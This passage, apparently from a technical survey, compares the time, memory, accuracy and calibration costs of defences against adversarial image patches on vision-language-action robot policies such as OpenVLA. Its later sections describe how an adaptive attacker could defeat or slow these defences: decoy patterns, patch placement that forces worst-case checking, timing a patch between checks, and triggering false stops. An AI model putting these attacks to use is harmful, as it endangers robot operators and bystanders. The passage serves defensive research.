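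Even an attacker who can place a patch only once gets many tries, because the robot encounters the patch in every rollout until someone removes it. If a defence reduced the chance of a patch-induced failure to 10% per rollout, and the rollouts were independent, the chance of at least one such failure in ten rollouts would still be 65%. The failures might not arouse suspicion, since the undefended OpenVLA fails about a quarter of LIBERO rollouts even without a patch.

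## What the defences cost in time, accuracy and hardware

Developers often describe perception defences as cheap. Zhang and colleagues promise "zero inference overhead" for SARF, which retrains the visual encoder. *RECLAIM* presents its filter as "training-free", and *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* calls its joint check, VPC, "lightweight". Each description fits one kind of cost and leaves out others. A defence can require:

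- training before the robot goes into use
- extra time for each action
- extra memory
- some of the robot's success when there is no attack
- false alarms, which lead to unnecessary edits or stops
- calibration data, camera measurements or extra sensors.

In their survey of embodied-agent security, Liu and colleagues recommend that every evaluation report a similar list of costs. They point out that a robot that always refused to act would resist nearly every attack but be useless. Most of the robot studies report only some of these costs.

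### Retrained encoders: training instead of delay

A retrained encoder has the same layers and number of parameters as the original, so each action takes the same time and memory as before. The extra computation happens during training, where Xu and colleagues used 16 images in each of up to 50,000 iterations, or up to 800,000 images counting repeats. SARF needs more computation per image because it runs the policy's backbone as well as the encoder.

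None of these groups reports how many hours training took. Yin and Zhang used an A100 data-centre processor for APFT, their extension of SARF. They limited defence tests to OpenVLA to keep the computation manageable, which suggests that computing demands matter even to a research laboratory.

Training time also depends on how many encoders need retraining. OpenVLA has a separate fine-tuned version for each LIBERO suite, so protecting it on the whole benchmark takes four retrained encoders, unless the team reuses parameter changes from one suite on another. π0 has one version for all four suites, so it needs only one retrained encoder. A company that updates its policy every month would have to repeat the training each time.

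### RECLAIM's average hides a pause

*RECLAIM* gives the most detailed timings of any patch defence for robots. They were measured with OpenVLA running on RTX 4090 consumer graphics cards and a UADA patch in view. The third column is the mean multiplied by 220, the maximum number of steps in a Spatial suite rollout. APEX's mean comes from the Object and Goal suites only.

| Defence | Mean time per action | Computing time for 220 actions | Extra memory |
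|---|---|---|---|
| None | 265 ms | 58 seconds | |
| RECLAIM | 549 ms | 2 minutes | Almost none |
| PAD | 2,420 ms | 9 minutes | 4.3 GiB |
| APEX | 6,264 ms | 23 minutes | 4.5 GiB |

On average, RECLAIM roughly doubles the time per action, but no single action takes 549 ms. Most steps take 263 ms, the same as without a defence. At every twentieth step, RECLAIM compares edited images, and that step takes 5.85 seconds. A cycle of 20 steps therefore lasts

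19 × 0.263 + 5.85 ≈ 10.8 seconds,

compared with 5.3 seconds for the undefended robot. More than half of the cycle goes into one step.

LIBERO's simulator advances only when it receives an action, so the scene stands still during this pause and the success rates don't reflect the delay. A real scene keeps changing, and Gao and colleagues note that a target position can be out of date by the time the robot has finished computing.

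How much this matters depends on the task and the controller. OpenVLA outputs small changes in position, so an arm that completes each one and then waits would hold still for almost six seconds. That is harmless if the arm is reaching for a bowl on a table, but if it is pouring from a jug, the liquid keeps flowing. An object on a conveyor belt moving at 10 cm a second would travel almost 60 cm. An arm that kept moving at its last commanded speed would be more dangerous, because at 5 cm a second it would cover 29 cm without using a new image.

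A robot can hide some of the delay by carrying out stored actions while it computes the next ones. Gao and colleagues point out that engineers then have to decide when to replace the stored actions with ones based on new observations. If an adversarial patch is in view, the stored actions may already be wrong.

The schedule also leaves a gap between checks. If someone places a patch just after a full comparison, the robot may take 19 actions, which need about five seconds of computing, before RECLAIM checks for it. The patches in the experiment were in view from the start, so the results do not show what happens when a patch appears between checks.

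A full comparison takes about as long as 22 ordinary runs of the policy. Engineers could shorten the pause by processing several edited images at once. They could also run the comparison on a second graphics card while the robot continues, which would require another 14.4 GiB of memory for a second copy of the policy. *RECLAIM* reports neither option.

PAD's speed depends heavily on how it is coded, so a slow filter may just need better code. *RECLAIM* rewrote the part of PAD that calculates mutual information, and its time on the first frame fell from 8.3 seconds to 0.08 seconds with identical output. *RECLAIM* estimates that the original PAD would have taken 10.6 seconds per action, more than four times as long as the rewritten version.

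RECLAIM's advantage is clearer in memory use. OpenVLA alone needs 14.4 GiB at its peak, so a 16 GiB card could barely fit the policy with RECLAIM, but not with PAD or APEX.

### What CertVLA's policy runs mean in seconds

CertVLA, the masking defence with a certificate, runs the policy 27 to 651 times per decision when it uses 25 masks. Lu and colleagues report no timings in their main results, but they can be estimated roughly from OpenVLA's 265 ms per run. At that speed, 27 runs in sequence would take about 7 seconds and 651 would take almost 3 minutes. A rollout with 220 decisions would take 26 minutes at best and more than 10 hours at worst.

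Batching would reduce this considerably. The 25 checks for one first mask are independent, so a graphics card can process them together. OpenVLA produces its seven tokens one at a time and reads the language model's parameters from memory for each. A batch reads them once per token for all its images, so it takes less than 25 times as long as a single image. However, batching needs more memory and loses some of the benefit of early stopping, because it runs checks that a one-at-a-time program would have skipped.

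Action chunks spread the checking time over several movements. If a policy carries out eight movements per decision, as OpenVLA-OFT does, 7 seconds of checking averages about 0.9 seconds per movement. The robot still has to wait the full 7 seconds before each chunk, unless it computes while moving.

Engineers can also improve accuracy by using more, smaller masks, but the defence then takes longer. When Lu and colleagues did this with the patch limit kept at 38 pixels, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under attack rose substantially, and both policies they tested received more certificates. Under the covering rule, a grid of 64 masks needs masks only 61 pixels wide instead of 75, so each hides 7% of the image instead of 11%. But even if the first anchor passes, the number of runs rises from 27 to 66, which would take about 17 seconds at OpenVLA's speed.

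Setting up CertVLA could take longer than running it. Calibration has to try every pair of masks on every decision in a set of clean rollouts, and it cannot stop early. With 25 masks, each decision requires 325 different images, even if the program reuses results. At 265 ms per image, one 220-step rollout would take more than 5 hours without batching. A policy that acts in chunks makes far fewer decisions, so its setup would be much shorter.

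### A check that costs more during an attack

Unlike RECLAIM, VPC does not run on a fixed schedule. While the image and the joint readings agree, it mainly reuses embeddings the encoder has already produced, so it should add little time.

After an alarm, VPC calculates 16 gradients and runs the encoder again for every square it masks. A 50-pixel patch touches 16 to 25 of OpenVLA's squares, so hiding all of it could take up to 25 more encoder runs. The published procedure clears its masks at every step, so a patch that stays in view would trigger this work each time. The encoder is much smaller than the whole policy, which limits the delay, but the study gives no timings with or without an alarm.

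False alarms trigger the same work when there is no patch. With OpenVLA, VPC raised false alarms on 2.8% of clean frames in Spatial, 2.3% in Long, 1.5% in Goal and none in Object. At that rate, a full 520-step rollout in Long would have about 12 false alarms.

### Throughput on an industrial arm

Finished tasks per hour matter more to a factory than milliseconds per decision. Zhang and colleagues, whose defence removes backdoor triggers from the image, counted the task cycles an industrial arm completed in ten minutes of continuous work.

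| Computer | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 graphics card | 31 | 32 |
| Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots | 32 | 29 |

On the Jetson, the arm completed three fewer cycles with the defence, a drop of 9%, and the average cycle lengthened from about 19 to 21 seconds. On the RTX 4090, it completed one more cycle with the defence than without it. That difference is presumably noise, so the true loss on the Jetson could be smaller or larger than 9%. Without the defence, the arm worked about as fast on the Jetson as on the much more powerful RTX 4090, which suggests that its movements took up most of each cycle.

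These results show that a filter can add little delay in practice when the policy is quick and the arm is slow. They don't carry over to RECLAIM or CertVLA, which run a large VLA many times for some decisions. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether a trigger was in view during the timing test. If not, the defence may have had little to clean.

### Success lost without an attack

RECLAIM lowered OpenVLA's average clean success rate only slightly, from 68.8% to 67.5%, but the rate rose from 60% to 70% on Goal and fell from 50% to 30% on Long. Each suite had only 20 clean rollouts, so the drop on Long means four fewer successes and could be chance.

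Tests with harmless patches make chance a less likely explanation. On Long, RECLAIM lowered the success rate from 43.3% to 18.3% with a shuffled patch and from 53.3% to 28.3% with a grey square, with 60 rollouts behind each figure. The areas RECLAIM edited barely overlapped these patches, so it was probably editing other parts of the scene. With RECLAIM, the success rate on Long was 38.3% under the UADA patch and 30% without a patch, so the defence itself may limit the robot more than the patch does on these tasks.

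How much it matters that a defence lowers success when there is no attack depends on how often attacks occur. Let *p* be the share of rollouts with a UADA patch in view. On the Long suite, the undefended robot succeeds in 50% × (1 − *p*) of rollouts, and the robot with RECLAIM succeeds in 30% × (1 − *p*) + 38.3% × *p*. RECLAIM therefore raises the overall success rate only if *p* is above 34%. With the averages over all four suites, the threshold is about 2%. This calculation counts all failures equally. If attacked robots do more damage than robots that just miss their target, the defence is worth using at a lower *p*.

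The reported losses are smaller for the other defences. With VPC, OpenVLA's average stayed at 68%. Its largest drop was 3 points, on Goal, which chance could easily produce in 100 rollouts. The loss was 1.5 points with embedding matching and 0.1 with APFT.

If rollouts are independent, these changes have standard errors of about 0.8 points for embedding matching, 3 points for VPC and 7 points for RECLAIM. Lu and colleagues do not report CertVLA's success rate without an attack, although its masks hide part of the scene even when there is no patch.

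### Calibration and sensors

VPC and RECLAIM use joint sensors that most arms already have, so they need no new hardware. The main work they require is calibration. This may take a day in a factory cell with a bolted camera, but it becomes regular maintenance on a robot whose camera often moves.

Retraining an encoder requires only recorded images and their instructions, not camera measurements. Defences that compare or collect views can require new equipment, such as a separate secured camera for ViSTR-GP or a movable one for Embodied Active Defense.

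### Why an adaptive attacker raises the cost

The figures so far for added time, lost accuracy and extra hardware come mostly from tests in which the attacker ignored the defence. A team that expects an attacker to adapt would have to make the defence stronger, and researchers have measured these effects for only a few such changes.

Larger masks lowered CertVLA's success rate. More frequent checks take more time. The version of RECLAIM without memory, which checked at every step, needed 9.6 policy runs per step (about 2.5 seconds at 265 ms per run) instead of 2.1.

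Evidence also suggests that the protection from retraining does not last. Embedding matching almost completely failed against a later attack on the policy's attention, and the encoders that resisted that attack needed more demanding training.

The remaining increases are estimates based on how the defences work. If Xu and colleagues had optimized each of their 50 training patches for as long as the patch in their actual attack, training would have taken a total of 2.5 million attack steps instead of 50,000. More varied training can also remove information the robot needs. For example, a policy trained against coloured light stopped telling colours apart.

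A team using RECLAIM might run full comparisons more often, so that a new patch affects the robot for less time. If each comparison still took 5.85 seconds, the mean time per step would be 0.8 seconds with a comparison every ten steps and 1.4 seconds with one every five. With one every two or three steps, RECLAIM would be as slow as PAD.

An attacker can also try to slow down the defence itself. A few harmless patterns that attract attention could make RECLAIM test its maximum of 45 new edits, lengthening the pause to about 12 seconds. A picture of a robot arm on the wall might keep VPC in its compute-intensive mode throughout a rollout.

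An attacker may be able to trigger CertVLA's worst case just by choosing where to place the patch. The program tries its masks in a fixed order. If the patch lies in the corner that only the last mask covers, each earlier first mask may pass 24 checks before the last check exposes the patch, and the program then needs all 651 runs. Engineers could counter this by starting with the mask that worked at the previous decision, since the proof does not depend on the order. If that mask passed again, the number of runs would fall to 27.

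If a robot stops whenever its defence gives an uncertain result, an attacker can halt a production line by causing such results. Liu and colleagues warn that relying only on checks at the action and execution stages can increase false stops and make a robot less available. They suggest running fast geometric checks all the time and slower checks only when something looks wrong. This saves time in normal use, but an attacker could deliberately trigger the slower checks.

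### The defences side by side

The table compares the defences on OpenVLA, with success rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites unless noted. The rows come from different experiments, with different patches, placements and numbers of rollouts, so small differences mean little. Only PAD, APEX and RECLAIM were tested on the same patches under the same conditions. CertVLA was tested only on patches within its size limit, using a version of OpenVLA with extra training on masked images.

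| Defence | Access needed | Success without an attack, before → after | Added delay | Success under UADA | Adaptive test on a robot task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding matching | Encoder parameters | 74.7% → 73.2% | None | 21.7% | Unclear |
| SARF | Encoder parameters, backbone attention | 77% → 77% | None | 73% | Yes, with its own attack |
| APFT | Encoder parameters, backbone attention | 76.8% → 76.7% | None | 75.0% | Yes, with its own attack |
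| PAD | Camera image | Not reported | 2.2 seconds per action | 40.8% | No |
| APEX | Camera image | Not reported | 6.0 seconds per action | 47.5% (Object and Goal only) | No |
| RECLAIM | Attention, action probabilities, joint angles, camera calibration | 68.8% → 67.5% (Long: 50% → 30%) | 0.28 seconds on average, with pauses of 5.9 seconds | 52.9% | No |
| VPC | Embeddings, gradients, control of attention, joint angles, camera calibration | 68% → 68% | Not reported | 64% | Yes, two versions of UADA on one suite |
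| CertVLA | Predicted actions, clean rollouts | Not reported | About 7 seconds to 3 minutes per decision without batching (estimate) | 94.0% under small patches from earlier attacks | No, but the proof covers adaptive patches in certified rollouts |
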